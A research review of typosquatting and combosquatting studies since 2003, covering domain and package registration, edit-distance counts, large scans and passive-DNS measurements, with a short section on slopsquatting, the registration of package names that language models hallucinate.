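# Typosquatting and combosquatting research since 2003, and what it predicts for names proposed by AI models

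## How names are registered and how squatters use lookalikes

Typosquatting is the registration of a misspelling of a known name to catch people who mistype it. It started with internet domains, where someone who drops a letter from a popular website's address lands on a stranger's page. Squatters later did the same with software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download by name. Language models have made a variant possible that doesn't depend on typing errors. A model sometimes proposes a package or website that doesn't exist, and whoever registers that name first receives the traffic from people and automated agents that follow the model's advice.

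Every form of squatting is possible because a stranger can register almost any unregistered name in a few minutes, and hardly anyone checks first whether they have a good reason to want it.

### Buying a domain

A domain name such as example.com stands in for the numeric address of a computer on the internet. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates these names, has contracts with registries and registrars. A registry keeps the master list of names with one ending; Verisign is the registry for .com. A registrar sells names to the public, and more than two thousand registrars hold ICANN's accreditation, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). The buyer gives the registrar their own name, postal address, email address and phone number. The registrar sends the request to the registry, which adds the domain name to its list if it is free. Registries also publish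 their lists as "zone files", according to ICANN's *Domain Name Industry*. Much of the research on squatting is possible because outsiders can get the .com zone file and search it for lookalikes of any name.

A domain name costs little, but its owner has to keep paying for it. In April 2026 Verisign (2026) announced that its yearly wholesale fee for a .com name would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November, and registrars add their own margin. A squatter with ten thousand domains has to decide every year which ones still bring in enough to cover the fee. Owners of .com and .net names renewed 75% of those that came due in the last quarter of 2025, so many names go back on the market each year. Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026) puts growth across all endings at 29.9 million names in the year to mid-2026.

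Domain names are registered first come, first served. According to *How do disputes about domain names get resolved?* by CENTR, the association of Europe's national registries, registries generally do not check whether a registrant has a right to a name, apart from names that the law blocks or that a registry reserves for governments. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gave the reasons in its *Frequently Asked Questions* in the early 2000s: easy registration stimulates business, it is hard to determine who holds the rights to a name, and screening names in advance is hard to reconcile with freedom of expression. A trademark owner can complain under dispute rules and laws that date from 1999, but only after the squatter has registered the name.

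### Publishing a package

Programmers get most of their packages from public registries. Python has PyPI, and JavaScript has npm, which GitHub runs. People register names with these registries themselves, without a registrar or a fee.

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Packaging Python Projects* describes how a newcomer can publish a package by writing a short description file, picking a name that nobody on PyPI has taken, opening an account, confirming an email address and uploading the files with one command. The steps include no review, and the package then has a public page and can be installed by anyone. Since January 2024 PyPI has required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for every upload. This makes it harder to steal an established author's account but doesn't stop a stranger from opening a new one.

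PyPI deals with malicious packages mainly after they are public. It processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). These times are measured from when somebody files a report, and a package may have been public for a while before then.

A wrong package can also do damage sooner than a wrong website, because installation itself may run the author's code. PyPI distributes packages as "wheels", which are ready to use, and as source distributions, which the user's machine has to build. Pip, Python's standard installer, prefers wheels and falls back on source. In a security notice on Openwall (2026), pip's maintainers described installing source from an untrusted index as "already an unsafe operation that executes code during install time".

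Andrew Nesbitt's *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes how npm used to let every package in an installation, including those pulled in by other packages, run scripts on the user's machine, although very few need to. The rival installers pnpm and Bun had already switched this off when npm did the same in version 12, in July 2026. Under the new default, described in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), install scripts run only if the user has allowed them. This closes one route for attackers, but a package's code still runs as soon as the user's program loads it.

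### Edit distance

To search a zone file for misspellings, a researcher needs a rule for what counts as one. The usual rule is edit distance: the number of single-letter insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps of neighbouring letters that turn one name into another. In 2010 Moore and Edelman, in *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting*, illustrated it with the name facebook. Each of these is at distance one:

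- faceboolk (an inserted l)
- facebok (a deleted o)
- faceboik (an i in place of an o)
- faceboko (the last two letters swapped)

Two such steps give distance two, as when facebook loses an o and then swaps its a and c to become fcaebok. Moore and Edelman cite Damerau, one of the two people the measure is named after, who found that a single such step accounts for 80% of spelling errors. They also propose a stricter measure, fat-finger distance, which counts only letters that are next to each other on the keyboard. Faceboik qualifies because i is next to o, but facebozk does not because z is farther away.

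Domain labels in ASCII use 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, 37 symbols in all. A name of *n* characters can be changed by a single edit in 75*n* + 36 ways: *n* deletions, *n* − 1 swaps of adjacent characters, 36*n* substitutions and 37(*n* + 1) insertions. For facebook that is 636, or 622 after removing duplicates and names that start or end with a hyphen. At a wholesale price of $10.97 each, registering all 622 in .com would cost about $6,800 a year, which a large company can easily afford. There are more than 100,000 names two edits away, and registering them all would cost more than a million dollars a year.

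Edit distance works badly on short names because changing one letter often produces another firm's legitimate address. Moore and Edelman excluded names of fewer than five letters for this reason. *Squatspotting*, a 2025 scan of lookalikes of popular domains by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, set the minimum at six.

### The family of tricks

Misspelling is only one way to reach a wrong name. The tricks differ mainly in where the mistake happens.

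| Trick | Where the mistake happens | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | the typing hand | eexample.com for example.com |
| Combosquatting | the reader's judgement | example-login.com |
| Changed ending | memory | example.org for example.com |
| Lookalike characters | the eye | example.com with a Cyrillic а for the Latin a |
| Soundalikes | the ear | utube.com for youtube.com |
| Bit errors | computer hardware | dxample.com for example.com |
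| Hallucinated names | the language model | a plausible package for reading some file format, where no such package exists |

Wung and colleagues use "typosquatting" for the whole family of lookalike names. The narrower sense, misspellings only, is more useful, because a short program can list every misspelling but not every combosquat. Combosquatting means registering a known brand name with extra words attached, and the possible additions are unlimited. Wung and colleagues could generate misspellings, changed endings and soundalikes by brute force, using 2,178 pairs of words that sound the same for the soundalikes. To find combosquats, they had to search records of existing names. Combosquats are also harder for users to spot, because example-login.com is spelled correctly and might well be the brand's own, while eexample.com looks wrong on a second reading.

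The domain system stores only plain letters, digits and hyphens, so a name in another script is encoded in a form that begins with "xn--". Because the browser may convert it back to the original script for display, a squatter can use lookalike characters to register a different name that looks the same on screen. Bit errors can also send a request to the wrong domain without any human mistake. The letters e and d are stored as 01100101 and 01100100, so one faulty bit in memory can send a request for example.com to dxample.com.

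A hallucinated name is a package, domain or repository name that a language model proposes but that did not exist at the time. A hallucinated domain is called a phantom domain. Unlike the other entries in the table, a hallucinated name need not be based on or resemble a well-known name, so a search for names similar to popular ones can miss it.

Most of these tricks also work on package registries, except changing the ending, since package names have none. Package confusion is any attack in which a user installs the wrong package because of its name. It includes dependency confusion, where a public package takes the name of a company's private one.

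### From kaplan.com to slopsquatting

Squatting is about as old as the commercial web. Moore and Edelman begin their account in 1994, when the test-preparation company Princeton Review registered kaplan.com to divert people looking for its competitor. Other squatters bought valuable names and asked their natural owners for small ransoms. Once domains needed yearly renewal, squatters also raced to register names whose owners had forgotten to pay. By 1999 they were registering misspellings. Package registries became a target in the 2010s, because registering a misspelled name there was free and installing the package could run the squatter's code.

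In its strict sense, slopsquatting means registering a hallucinated package name so that people or agents who follow the model's suggestion install it. The word dates from April 2025. Nesbitt, who created the open-source package database Ecosyste.ms, recalls talking with Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, about the logs that registries keep of requests for nonexistent packages. They discussed how those logs could show which hallucinated names would be most valuable to a squatter. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", after "slop", slang for careless AI output, and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, used the word on 8 April, and four days later the programmer Willison reproduced Nesbitt's definition, which calls it "the AI brother of typosquatting". Nesbitt credits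 the security researcher Bar Lanyado with documenting the attack in 2023.

### The four steps of an attack

To do harm with a lookalike name, a squatter must, in order, find a candidate name, register it, receive a visitor who arrives by mistake, and benefit from the visit. Blocking any step stops the attack, and tests of defences place a check at one step and count what gets past it. Most studies observe only one or two of the steps, which is the main reason their numbers are so hard to compare.

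Squatters can easily find candidate names. They can enumerate misspellings, guess combosquats, and collect names that language models hallucinate. Experiments on models cover only this generation of names. Researchers ask a model many coding questions and check whether the packages in its answers exist. A high rate of invented names means more opportunity for squatters, but until someone registers a name, a user who tries to install it gets only an error message.

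Registration leaves the best public record. Researchers scan for lookalikes by comparing lists of candidates with the names people have registered, and they use long-term records of domain lookups to follow names that no program could have listed in advance. When a registry changes its price or a court changes its rules, researchers sometimes get a natural experiment, in which an event not arranged for research treats similar cases differently. None of these methods shows why someone registered a name. A lookalike may be a defensive registration, which a brand owner makes to keep others from using the name, or it may belong to an unrelated business with a similar name.

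Arrivals are harder to see from outside. Some researchers register wrong names and count the arrivals, while others use lookup logs. The registry logs that Nesbitt and Larson discussed are unusual in that they record arrivals at names nobody has registered yet. Nesbitt has heard these logs called "toxic waste", because a list that could help a registry block names in advance could also show an attacker which names to register.

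Domain and package squatting differ most in what the squatter gains. Many squatted domains are parked, meaning they have no content of their own and usually show advertisements or an offer to sell. Others forward the visitor to a competitor or imitate a login page to collect passwords. Most estimates of what these domains earn come from outsiders, since squatters do not publish accounts. A malicious package can succeed with a single installation on the right machine, because its code runs with the user's permissions. The evidence on packages comes largely from collections of malicious uploads, which include only the attacks that were caught.

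## Scans of registered misspellings of popular domains

Most of what researchers know about typosquatting on the web comes from scans. They choose popular sites, use a program to list misspellings of each site's name, check which are registered, visit those with an automated browser, and sort the pages into types such as advertising, malware or ordinary business sites.

Estimates of the share of .com names that are misspellings range from about 1% in one study to 20% in another. The share of lookalikes that researchers label malicious ranges from 0.25% to 79%. Most of this variation comes from choices the researchers made, and probably little of it from changes in squatting.

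### One squatter's domains

The earliest large study, Edelman's *Large-Scale Registration of Domains with Typographical Errors* (2003), started from one squatter instead of a list of sites. It listed more than 8,800 domains that Edelman traced to John Zuccarini, whom a US court had barred from registering misspellings the year before. Zuccarini used several business names and often gave false contact details, so Edelman identified his domains by combining entries in WHOIS (the public directory of domain owners) with the choice of registrar, the server settings and the content of the pages. About 90% of the domains sent visitors to the same sexually explicit site, although many were misspellings of sites that children use.

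Edelman's list shows that one person could hold thousands of misspellings at once, but not how many other squatters there were or which sites they preferred. It also didn't identify every target, and Edelman asked readers to suggest which site a name such as woldmap.com imitated. To learn how common squatting was, researchers had to start with the sites that squatters imitate.

### Generating the misspellings

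An *n*-letter name allows 75*n* + 36 single edits, but some of them produce the same string. For example, adding an f before or after the f in facebook gives ffacebook. Each letter of the name produces one such duplicate, which leaves at most 74*n* + 36 different strings, or 628 for an eight-letter name. Facebook has two fewer, because deleting either o gives the same result and swapping the two o's changes nothing. Four of the remaining 626 begin or end with a hyphen, which the domain system doesn't allow, leaving 622.

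Few people would type most of these misspellings. Fat-finger distance excludes most of them because it counts only slips between neighbouring keys. For example, facebook has 288 possible one-character substitutions, since each of its eight letters can become any of 36 other characters. Only about 35 of these replace a letter with one next to it on a US keyboard.

*Strider Typo-Patrol* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006), from Microsoft Research, generated misspellings from five typing slips: leaving out the dot after "www", leaving out a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, hitting a neighbouring key instead of the right one, and hitting an extra key (the same one twice, or a neighbour). This gave 3,136 names for the 30 most popular sites, about 105 per site. *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) used nearly the same slips but counted an extra letter only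 when it doubled the one before. Its list for the 500 most popular sites had 28,179 names, about 56 per site.

The choice of rule has a large effect on how crowded the neighbourhood of a popular name appears to be.

| Scan | Sites | Misspellings tried | Names generated | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 most popular | missing dot only | 10,000 | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 most popular | five typing slips | 3,136 | 71% |
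| Wang and colleagues | 30 frequent phishing targets | five typing slips | 3,780 | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 children's sites | five typing slips | 7,094 | 38% |
| Agten and colleagues | 500 most popular | five typing slips | 28,179 | 61% |
| Wung and colleagues | 721 popular sites | any single edit | about 450,000 | about 10% |

The last row is an estimate that compares the 46,511 one-edit names Wung and colleagues found with the 624 valid strings possible for each site, assuming names average eight letters. The studies also define "in use" slightly differently. Wang and colleagues counted names that were active on the day, Agten and colleagues counted names reachable at least once in seven months, and Wung and colleagues counted names that resolved to an address. Even so, the gap between 10% and 61% is too large for these details to explain. Squatters seem to selectively register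 the misspellings that people are likely to make.

Agten and colleagues saw the same preference in their list. Squatters had taken a larger share of the missing-dot names than of any other kind of misspelling, while fewer than 40% of the neighbouring-key substitutions were in use. For sites with names of up to eight characters, on average more than three quarters of the generated misspellings were in use.

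### False matches and the two totals

Moore and Edelman generated a far wider set of possible misspellings, then corrected for the errors this caused. They started with the 6,000 most popular sites in June 2009 and kept the 3,264 that ended in .com and had at least five letters. For each, they listed every string up to two edits away, plus strings with a stray "www" at the front or "com" at the end. The resulting hundreds of millions of strings are too many to look up one at a time, but a program can quickly compare them with the .com zone file. Of the nearly 81 million names in the file, 1,910,738 matched.

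Many of these matches were coincidences. Hotels becomes motels with one edit and models with two, and neither is a misspelling. Two substitutions leave only four letters of a six-letter name unchanged, and there are so many short words, acronyms and company names that some will be that close by chance. Almost no names except typos are within two edits of a 16-letter name.

To estimate how many matches were genuine typos, Moore and Edelman checked 2,195 randomly chosen matches by hand, spread over target names of five to fifteen letters. Nearly all matches one edit away from the target were genuine, whatever the length of the name. False matches were common at two edits, especially for short names, but less so when both edits involved neighbouring keys. They then weighted every match by the accuracy measured for its type. For example, if 40% of the two-edit matches for names of a certain length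 were genuine, each counted as 0.4 of a typo domain.

The correction lowers the count much more for some sites than for others. Of the 5,731 registered names within two edits of google.com, an estimated 2,537 were typos. The count for hotels.com fell from 4,465 to 1,865, while all 1,904 matches for freecreditreport.com counted as typos. The estimated total across the 3,264 sites is about 938,000 typo domains (95% interval 711,000 to 1.24 million), or 1.2% of all .com names in 2009.

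The interval reflects the uncertainty from checking only a sample. It doesn't cover typos three edits away, misspellings under other endings, or typos of the millions of less popular sites. The true number of typo domains was therefore higher, but it's hard to say by how much.

Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues (2014), in *The Long "Taile" of Typosquatting Domain Names*, took the 488,113 .com names of at least five characters among the million most popular sites and found 4.7 million registered names one edit away from them. They drew four samples of 1,000 names each, three from different bands of popularity and one from the whole .com zone, and inspected them by hand. For the most popular sites, they confirmed the earlier result that most one-edit matches are typosquats. For less popular sites only about half were, and in many cases they couldn't decide because the page didn't load.

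They used the samples to tune an automatic classifier. Its inputs included the length of the name, the popularity of the target, the number of other lookalikes on the same name server (the computer that answers lookups for a domain), and signs of parking. Applying the classifier to the whole .com zone, they estimated that 53% of names were one edit away from another .com name and that 20%, about 21.2 million, were "true typos".

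The estimate rises from about 1% to 20% mainly because Moore and Edelman looked for names that imitate one of 3,264 popular sites, while Szurdi and colleagues looked for names that imitate any .com name. The second estimate is also much less reliable. Two small firms with similar names can each look like a misspelling of the other, and the zone file doesn't show which one customers were looking for. Szurdi and colleagues define a typosquatting domain as one registered to benefit from traffic meant for somebody else, which depends on the registrant's intent. Their "true typos" also include defensive registrations and parked pages without advertisements. If a parked domain's name resembles an obscure site's, an outside observer would struggle to tell whether the two are related. The 938,000 is the safer figure for typosquatting on well-known names, and the 20% is better read as a rough indication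 that squatting extends far beyond them.

Neither total measures harm, because a scan gives every registered name the same weight, whether it receives thousands of visitors or none. Only 6.8% of the candidates that Szurdi and colleagues found targeted the 10,000 most popular .com sites. They suspected these attracted a large part of the mistaken visits, and they left open whether the remaining 93% attracted many.

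### What the crawlers saw

To find out what squatters do with their names, Moore and Edelman sent a crawler, a program that loads web pages automatically, to 284,914 domains. They picked names that were very likely to be typos, using a limit of one edit for sites of five to nine letters and two edits for longer ones. Of these domains, 124,211 blocked the crawler, and it failed to classify another 70,729, often because the links on the page depended on scripts it couldn't follow.

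The best-known result of this crawl is that 80% of typo domains showed pay-per-click advertisements, but that figure covers only about a third of the domains visited. Moore and Edelman noticed that some "blocked" pages loaded normally from a different internet address and concluded that some hosts had recognised the crawler. They argued that the unseen pages were probably similar to the others, because 131,637 of them shared an address and a name server with domains that did show advertisements. If all of those carried advertisements too, the share over the whole crawl would be about 72%. This is a fair guess about who ran the pages but weaker evidence of what a person would have seen there, since a host that recognises crawlers can show them something different.

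A single crawl can't show whether a host is blocking visitors or is briefly down, or whether a domain always shows advertisements or did so only that day. Agten and colleagues partly addressed this by visiting all their generated names every day from April to October 2013. They collected 3.4 million pages, grouped them by appearance, and spent about two and a half person-months sorting the groups by hand, which covered 95% of the pages.

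Their daily counts show when the blocking occurred. From 4 to 6 June, the largest group of advertising pages shrank from its usual 2,136 domains to 1,049, and 97% of the missing domains were in one block of addresses linked to the parking company Oversee.net. In late August, another 1,675 domains went blank or showed errors. More than 90% of these were parked with the company Sedo, and the change came in the same week that the researchers sped up their crawler ahead of a power cut. Some other domains that were always blank showed content when a researcher visited through a proxy server in another country. Blank pages made up 11.6% of everything the crawlers collected.

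In daily visits, about 65% of the malicious domains stayed in one category for the whole period, but others switched, some as many as 79 times. One misspelling of YouTube changed on every visit, alternating between advertisements, a scam and a redirect that collected a sales commission. A study that visits each domain only once would miss these changes.

Agten and colleagues found that 13,526 of the 17,172 names that were ever reachable, or 79%, hosted malicious content on at least one day. Their very broad definition of malicious includes pages that only show advertisements or offer the domain for sale, on the grounds that the owner profits from other people's typing errors. Plain advertising made up about half of all pages. "Scam" pages, which try to obtain personal details or get the visitor to install malware, made up 2.4%.

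Publishing a scan can change the results of later scans. Wang and colleagues began posting the domains of one large squatter online in December 2005. By mid-March 2006, 1,668 of the 2,182 domains they had reported were no longer active.

### Squatspotting's 2.3 million names

The most recent of these scans, run by Wung and colleagues in September and October 2024, covered eight ways of making lookalikes and found 2,305,556 names that resolved to an address. Only about 362,000 of these (16%) are misspellings in the narrow sense, meaning one or two edits from the original with the ending unchanged. The rest have a different ending, added words, or a combination of techniques.

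Some of the 2.3 million matches may not be registered. A registry can make every name under its ending resolve, whether or not the name has an owner. More than a million of the matches came from taking the 46,511 misspellings that had resolved under their original ending and trying each one under many other endings. Among the names that resolved but showed no page, 41,854 were on a name server that appears to belong to the registry for .vg and 41,739 were on one that appears to belong to the registry for .la. No lookalike on either server showed a page. Both counts are slightly below 46,511, as one would expect if every name under both endings resolves. Wung and colleagues instead explain these names as ones that owners have registered but haven't started using.

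They sorted the names in a fixed order and removed each group before looking for the next:

- 374,776 pointed to private addresses that nobody on the public internet can reach.
- 5,739 were malicious. Google's Safe Browsing, a list of sites known for phishing or malware, contained 3,727 of these, and the other 2,012 were on servers that showed the same page as a listed site.
- 13,529 belonged to the brand itself.
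- 190,605 were on the servers of known parking companies, and most of these showed no page.
- 6,155 had moved to a new address since the lookup.
- 1,106,564, or 48%, showed no page and gave no other clue.
- 608,188 did show a page.

Of the 608,188 domains, the researchers classified 311,108 as parked because a screenshot resembled a known parking page, and 56,197 as parked because many domains showed the same placeholder. Another 10,493 led to the brand's real site. The researchers classified the remaining 230,390 as legitimate sites unrelated to the brand.

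Wung and colleagues labeled a page legitimate if none of their other tests caught it. Many of these pages will belong to real businesses, since unrelated firms often have similar names, but a phishing page that Google hadn't yet listed would also have counted as legitimate.

### The malicious share

The 5,739 malicious names are a quarter of 1% of the total, and Wung and colleagues conclude that typosquatting is mostly done for grey-area profit. Szurdi and colleagues had reached a similar view. On each of the twelve blacklists they checked, popular sites were more likely to appear than their misspellings. Over more than two years, Safe Browsing had listed 1.9% of the popular sites for malware at some point, compared with 0.16% of the true typos.

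The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rely on Safe Browsing. A list of known threats misses pages that hide from whoever compiles it, and the crawls had already shown that parking hosts treat automated visitors differently. The malicious share also depends on which names are counted. About 71% of the names in the 2024 scan showed no page, including those on private addresses and parked names that didn't respond, so they could hardly have appeared malicious to a browser. Among the names that served a page, the malicious share is just under 1%.

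A stronger challenge comes from Infoblox's *Parked Domains Become Weapons with Direct Search Advertising* (2025). Infoblox sells security products that filter domain lookups, so it has an interest in the danger being large. Its researchers visited a misspelling of a bank's domain hundreds of times from different kinds of connection. They always got an ordinary parking page when they used a commercial VPN or a cloud provider, but never in more than 1,000 visits through home connections and the Tor anonymity network. The domain's owner sold the visit to an advertising network, which often resold it, and about 90% of the time the visitor reached a scam, malware or other unwanted content. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes David Brunsdon of Infoblox saying that each handoff profiles the device again, and that visitors who don't seem worth targeting go to a decoy such as Amazon's site.

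ICANN's researchers have also seen more "zero-click" redirection, in which a parked page forwards the visitor without any click, and have found that some of the older signs of a parked page are now less common. This affects the 2024 scan, which identified parked domains partly from a list of parking companies that was more than two years old and partly from resemblance to known parking pages. A crawler that received the decoy would have recorded a harmless parked domain.

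The 90% can't simply replace the quarter of 1%, because Infoblox concentrated on a few owners of large portfolios whose behaviour had already attracted its attention, and its total includes unwanted offers, such as antivirus subscriptions, that Safe Browsing would mostly not list. But a rough calculation shows how much the malicious share depends on the parked pages. Excluding placeholders, about 337,000 of the parked names in the 2024 scan served a page. A 2014 study, which Infoblox cites for comparison, estimated that parked domains led to malicious content less than 5% of the time. Even at 5%, about 1% of all 2.3 million names would be malicious, four times the reported figure. At 90%, the malicious names would make up 13% of all names and close to half of those that served any page.

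The date of the scan by Wung and colleagues also matters, because a few months later, in early 2025, Google stopped placing advertisements on parked domains unless the advertiser asked for it. According to Infoblox, domain owners' income fell sharply, and parking companies encouraged them to switch to selling visits directly.

The names without a web page may still be used for email, which a web crawler doesn't detect. Infoblox found that the owner of the bank lookalike also held a misspelling of Gmail's domain that was set up to receive email, and that criminals had used it in fraud campaigns against businesses.

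The low malicious share therefore shows only that Google's Safe Browsing list contains very few lookalike domains at any one time. It is a poor estimate of how often someone at home who mistypes an address reaches a malicious site, and the real figure is probably several times higher. None of the six scans repeatedly visited a random sample of parked lookalikes from home connections, which would give a usable estimate.

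## Long-term DNS records of brand names with added words

A program can list all 622 single-edit misspellings of facebook, but there are too many possible combosquats for anyone to list, buy or look up. Their number is finite only because the domain system allows at most 63 characters between dots. Adding one word from a vocabulary of 20,000 before or after a brand name, with or without a hyphen, gives 80,000 possible names. Holding them all in .com would cost the brand almost $880,000 a year in wholesale fees. Adding two words gives about 4.8 billion names, some twelve times the number of domain names registered worldwide.

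Researchers search records of past DNS lookups for names that contain a brand. This finds combosquats whatever words the squatters added, but only if someone looked up the name through a network that recorded lookups.

### Choosing the brands

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) was the first large study of combosquatting. It counted a domain as a combosquat if the domain contained the brand's name intact and did not result from one of the five typing slips that Wang and colleagues used in 2006. By this rule, example-login.com is a combosquat, while examplee.com and wwwexample.com are typos.

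The researchers started with the 500 most popular sites in the United States, according to Alexa's traffic ranking. By hand, they removed names that are ordinary words and names so short that they appear inside others, as Apple does in applejuice, Cisco in sanfrancisco and Citi in cities. This left 246 names. They added seven from politics, because of the 2016 election, and 15 from energy, for a total of 268 brands in 22 categories.

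Some ambiguous names seem to have remained in the data. The words that most often accompanied the seven travel brands were head, island, paris, hotel, garden and inn. That suggests Hilton was on the list, and that the count includes sites about Paris Hilton and Hilton Head Island, a resort town in South Carolina. Kintis and colleagues themselves note that thousands of sites unrelated to each other use Amazon's name.

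### The 468 billion records

The study used 468 billion DNS records spanning almost six years. Passive DNS, which records the lookups that ordinary users make, supplied 13.1 billion of them, with the number of lookups per day. These records came from the largest internet provider in the United States and cover January 2011 to October 2015. Active DNS, in which a program looks up a long list of names every day, supplied the other 455 billion from October 2015 to August 2016.

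About 97% of the records come from the last ten and a half months, while the findings about lifetimes and traffic are based on the other 3%. That 3% is still a very large sample, but it covers only one provider's customers in one country, so a combosquat aimed at people in Brazil or Japan could have received heavy traffic for years without appearing in it. Across both sources, Kintis and colleagues found 2.7 million combosquats.

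### Labelling abuse

To decide which of these were abusive, they relied on other people's detections. A domain counted as abusive if it appeared in any of four places:

- public blacklists (5,844 combosquats)
- a security company's spam trap, which collects unwanted email (6,400)
- records of the domains that malware contacted when researchers ran it in a laboratory (9,472)
- published reports on advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced groups that spy on chosen targets (65)

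To guard against false accusations, the researchers whitelisted sites that had stayed in Alexa's top 10,000 for more than 90 days in a row.

Together, the four sources identified 21,173 abusive domains, less than 1% of all the combosquats. Their separate counts add up to 21,781, so at most 608 domains appeared in more than one source. The overlap is small partly because each source looks for a different kind of abuse. But when independent lists overlap so little, each is probably missing many abusive domains, and the true number is likely to be several times higher.

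### The 1,000-day finding

Kintis and colleagues measured a domain's lifetime as the number of days between its first and last appearance in the passive DNS records. Almost half of all combosquats lasted at least 100 days, and almost 60% of the abusive ones lasted more than 1,000 days.

Most of the abusive domains lasted more than 1,000 days in the passive DNS records. Those records span 1,748 days, so these domains must have first appeared before the middle of January 2013, in the first two years of the records or earlier. One likely reason is that a domain that stays up longer has more chances to land on a blacklist, which makes the labelled group older than abusive domains in general. Lookups also continue after an attack has ended. When a security team seizes a domain and points it to a harmless server, infected machines keep looking it up. If a name expires and somebody else registers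 it, the records count both registrations as one lifetime. The finding therefore shows that abusive names are looked up for years, but not that the same person abused them all that time.

The delay before detection is more directly worrying. A fifth of the abusive combosquats appeared on a public blacklist almost 100 days after their first lookup, and for the malware records the share was 30%. By contrast, the spam trap caught more than half of its domains within a few days.

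Later studies report shorter times, mainly because they measured different intervals. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined scam texts reported by phone users. Of 100 randomly chosen domains in them, 67 were combosquats, and the median lifetime across 5,854 domains was 118 days. One delivery-themed name had first appeared in 2014, and scammers had probably registered it several times since. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) tracked phishing domains, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords or card details, for 39 months. Blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to detect the domains that attackers had registered themselves, and phishing domains stayed reachable for another 11.5 days on average.

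The most recent figures come from *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026). It covers 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks names against dozens of security scanners, and that at least five scanners had flagged. Among the domains the study classed as created by attackers, the median time from registration to first appearance was 60 days. But that class excludes any domain that was already three years old, on the assumption that it was a legitimate site that had been hacked. It would therefore also exclude the domain of a squatter who waited three years to use it, so the 60-day median can't refute the older finding.

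Mashood and Nabeel also found a brand name in 8.4% of the attacker-created domains. Logitech was the second most imitated brand in their results, with 5,900 domains, because they searched for its short form "logi", which is also the beginning of "login". Without those matches, the share would be 8.0%. Kintis and colleagues removed Apple and Cisco to avoid this kind of error.

### Combosquats and typos compared

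On any given day, Kintis and colleagues saw almost 100 times as many combosquats as typosquats of the same brands. The definitions favour combosquats, because the five typing slips can produce only a limited number of misspellings, while any name that contains the brand counts as a combosquat, including fan sites and coincidences.

Studies that count differently find different ratios. *Needle in a Haystack* (Tian, Jan and colleagues, 2018) searched 224 million DNS records for lookalikes of 702 brands. It counted combosquats only if they had a hyphen, but counted typos with any inserted character, not just one from a neighbouring key. Of the 657,663 lookalikes it found, 56% were combosquats and 25% were typos, a ratio of about two to one. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Zeng and colleagues in which typos were the majority but combosquats drew more traffic.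 The factor of 100 is therefore a poor guide to the relative size of the two problems, though combosquats are common enough that a scan for misspellings alone misses much of the squatting on big brands.

Lookups of combosquats in the passive DNS records rose every year, which Kintis and colleagues contrast with typosquatting. However, they plot lookup volumes only for all combosquats and for the abusive ones, and lookups of the abusive ones stayed nearly flat. The growth was in combosquats that no list had labelled as abusive.

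A website needs a certificate to offer the encrypted connection that browsers used to mark with a padlock. Kintis and colleagues found 691,182 certificates for combosquats and 3,011 for typosquats among 271 million in public logs. The difference is a further clue to how owners used the names, because someone who expects visitors to inspect an address has more reason to get a certificate than someone who shows advertisements to people who mistyped.

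### The added words

Half of the combosquats add at most eight characters to the brand, and 40% add a single word or fragment. "Free" and "online" are among the 20 most common additions across all categories. About half of the 20 relate to shopping, such as "store", "sale", "price", "cheap" and "buy", and two, "www" and "com", copy parts of a web address.

Many of the added words relate to the brand's business. Financial brands were combined with "account", "card", "service" and "update", and political sites with "vote", "elect" and "president". For couriers, a category containing only FedEx, the first words listed are "office" and "ground", which are names of real FedEx services. Some owners register a whole series of names, such as the eight used in one credit card scheme, which spelled out the same phrase a few letters at a time.

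Because the added words are predictable, researchers can list a useful part of the name space. Benjamin, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Shielding Brands*, combined 370 brands that phishers often target with 179 words such as secure, login and support. They searched for these and other lookalikes in one month of passive DNS data, which included failed lookups, unlike the older study's data. Among names with at least five characters, 210,307 had been looked up but were unregistered. Nearly all had fewer than 100 lookups, but one combosquat with a customer-support theme had 45,883, and a party with no visible link to the brand registered it after the measurement.

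### What visitors found

Kintis and colleagues also loaded about 1.1 million combosquatting domains in 100 automated browsers over four weeks. They first found 2,573 domains engaged in affiliate abuse, in which a domain forwards visitors to the real shop but adds a code that earns the squatter a commission. They then took the 40,299 domains with a login form, grouped them by appearance and compared the groups with the real sites. They found 174 phishing domains, of which 56 imitated Facebook and 48 imitated iCloud.

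For everything else they took the two most popular brands in each category, labelled 8,700 screenshots by hand and extended each label to pages that looked the same. Their figures work out as follows:

| What the page was | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Parked, broken or under construction | 76.9% |
| Unrelated to the brand and apparently harmless | 9.7% |
| Selling its own goods or services on the brand's name | 9.4% |
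| Affiliate abuse | 2.1% |
| Social engineering, such as fake surveys and malicious downloads | 1.8% |
| Phishing | 0.1% |

Kintis and colleagues classify the last four groups, 13.4% in all, as malicious. Without trademark abuse, which harms the brand more than the visitor, the share falls to about 4%. The type of abuse varies by brand. More than half of the abusive pages using PayPal's name were social engineering, while 62% of those using the name of Amazon, which pays commissions, were affiliate abuse.

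The phishing share is probably too low, because phishing pages are short-lived and many are hidden from crawlers. Tian and colleagues built a classifier that analyzed screenshots as well as code, and confirmed 1,175 phishing domains among their 657,663 lookalikes of all kinds, or 0.2%. More than 90% of these had stayed off the popular blacklists for at least a month. Kintis and colleagues found such hiding when they tested 505 combosquats that shared the same servers. Some behaved differently when the crawler identified itself as the Chrome browser, and some set a cookie on the first visit and showed a parked page on the second. One domain served either a parked page or a trojan at random.

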